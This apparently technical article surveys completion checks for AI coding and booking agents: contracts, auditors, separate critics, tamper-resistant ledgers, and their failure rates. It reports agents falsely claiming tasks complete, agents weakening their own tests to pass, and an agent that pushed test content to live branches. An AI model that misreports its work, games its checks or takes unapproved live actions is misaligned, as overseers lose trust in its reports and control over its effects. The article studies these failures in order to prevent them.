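Goal-Autopilot's reports were much more reliable than StateFlow's, but it completed far fewer tasks. In 750 runs on real software problems, it solved none and falsely reported five as complete. Across all tasks, it stalled 928 times, and in 866 of those runs a check of the plan stopped the run before the agent did anything.

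*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) uses three models in repeated rounds. A manager writes a contract for the next piece of work, an executor carries it out, and an auditor inspects the environment without changing it. The manager has no access to the environment and may record work as complete only if the auditor's report supports it. If the controller detects that the auditor changed the work, that report can't support completion.

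On WeaveBench, a set of 114 computer tasks that combine graphical programs with the command line, this raised the pass rate from 51.8% to 80.7% with the same model but used 2.3 times as many tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it raised the pass rate from 69.7% to 77.2% with 24% fewer tokens. Ma and colleagues also changed the planning and gave the executor a fresh context each round, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the auditor. The auditor used 19% to 38% of the tokens.

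Some coding agents let the user set the completion condition. The checker for Claude Code's `/goal` command reads only the transcript. OpenHands has a similar command that asks a second model to look for file contents, command output or test results, and sets a hard cap on the number of rounds. In OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the acting model must compare the goal with concrete evidence before marking it complete, and reaching the budget limit doesn't count as completion.

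| Gate | Who sets the conditions | Main evidence | What authorises success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECT | A trusted author | Receipts from the run | Code |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | A model that can't see the agent's work | Checks of the finished environment | Code, using evidence reviewed by a model |
| Goal-Autopilot | A model, before the run | Test results | Code |
| LongHorizon-Harness | A manager model, each round | An auditor's inspection | The manager model |
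| Claude Code and OpenHands goals | The user | The transcript | A separate model |
| Codex goals | The user | Files, tests and logs | The acting model |

Asking the acting model to gather more evidence usually works less well than asking a separate model. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 designs with seven coding models. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, average accuracy rose by 0.7 to 6.0 points when a gate made the acting model recheck its work, and by 5.9 to 9.5 points with a separate critic. Gates that rejected the work outright cost 1.60 to 1.76 times as much as the agent alone, while the critic cost 1.13 to 1.25 times as much.

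Both the acting model and the critic could run commands in the environment, so access alone doesn't explain the difference. The critic also started in a fresh context and was a different model, Qwen3.7-Plus, and either of these could have helped. In one run, the critic tested a calculation that the acting model had overlooked and found that the program wrote a minus sign where the required format had none.

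Gathering evidence can also damage finished work. One agent that was asked to recheck a website deployment published test content to the live branches and left it there, so the task failed. A booking agent could similarly issue another refund to prove that the refund tool works. Checks should therefore only read from live services, or run in a separate test environment.

### Who writes the contract

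The strictest gate can still approve incomplete work if the contract leaves something out. In early tests of Goal-Autopilot, a weak model turned a request for `hello.py` into a test for `hellopy.py`. In another task, the program had to reject a list of unsafe file paths, but the model reduced this to a single test for an error. The agent passed these tests and reported success, although its work didn't meet the original requests.

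Deng added a 61-line script that checks whether the file names and certain keywords in the request also appear in the plan. It caught all three false completions in that set of tests. Such a script can't check whether the plan means the right thing, and the full plan check was often too strict. In a separate test, the full check blocked 7 of 35 runs that would have produced correct work.

Agent-as-a-Verifier rejected a correct video-processing program for importing Python's standard `sys` module, because the task had named only three other libraries. In a document search, it treated the agent's own ranking as correct and approved the wrong document. When Sun and colleagues used a stronger model as the verifier, it no longer approved that document but still rejected the video program.

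A person can write the contract instead, but it has to be specific. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* recommends naming one measurable result and anything that must not change while the agent works. OpenAI also recommends describing when the agent should report that it is blocked. Users who find this difficult can ask Codex for a draft and correct it before the run starts.

A developer could write one contract and reuse it for flight changes. The controller would fill in the booking number from the passenger's account and the new date from the request. If a model has to interpret the date, the controller should show that date to the passenger before the run. Otherwise the contract could require the wrong date, and the agent could provide all the required evidence after booking the wrong flight.

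### When the ledger is wrong

A digest can show that a ledger has changed since the agent wrote the certificate, but not that the ledger was true. If the recording code mislabelled r4 as B-204, the invalid certificate in the booking example would pass. Liu notes that malicious recording code could invent an entire ledger without any internal contradictions. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), the descriptions of the tracing systems it compares don't report signatures or other protection against tampering, so users have to trust whoever holds the records.

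Even occasional errors in the record of completed steps can make an agent fail much more often. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tested a gate that used such a record to decide what an agent could do, and deliberately introduced errors, such as marking unfinished steps as done. A single false "done" mark was enough to make a run fail. The success rate fell from 98% to 72% with an average of about 0.8 errors per run, to 41% with about 1.9, and to 6% with 6.5.

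The acting model should at least not be able to edit the evidence. *StateGate* (2026) keeps the agent's claimed progress separate from an official record that only the controller can change, and its validator accepts only files that exist on disk. This prevents an agent from completing a step just by declaring it complete. But a file can exist and have incorrect contents, so the validator also has to inspect them.

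Correct evidence can also go out of date. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes computer-checked mathematics and discards the previous compiler result whenever the source changes. A booking controller could similarly discard r2 after any new request to change the flight. It should also look up the booking and refund again just before checking the certificate, because the airline or the payment service may have changed them without the agent's involvement.

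### Goals that are hard to check

Some goals have no independent record of the right answer. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested a finishing check for agents that use desktop software. The checking model received the task and access to the computer, but not the agent's account of its work or the expected values. It could detect that only 8 of 14 calendar events had been saved, even though the agent's downloaded copy contained all 14.

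This check approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Most contained wrong values or misunderstandings that it could not detect by looking for missing or misplaced files. When the checking model misunderstood the source in the same way as the agent, it reached the same wrong result, and direct access to the environment can't correct a misunderstanding they share.

The check was still useful, since eight of its nine rejections were correct and removing it lowered the agent's success rate from 26.9% to 23.1%. A developer can reasonably use such a check to find unfinished work, but its approval is weak evidence that the work is right.

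Yang and colleagues point out that reading the underlying file helps little when the goal is visual, as in image editing or page layout, because the result is the appearance. Requests such as "make this better" are even harder to check, because nobody has defined what counts as success.

Many tasks have some parts that code can check and others that need judgement. The agent in *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* requires a new file to compile before a model judges whether it meets the user's goal. A booking agent could use the same order, with code checking the date and the refund before a model judges whether the confirmation email is clear. The controller should record the model's opinion separately from the code's results, so that "the email is clear" isn't given the same weight as "the payment service shows one refund of €80".
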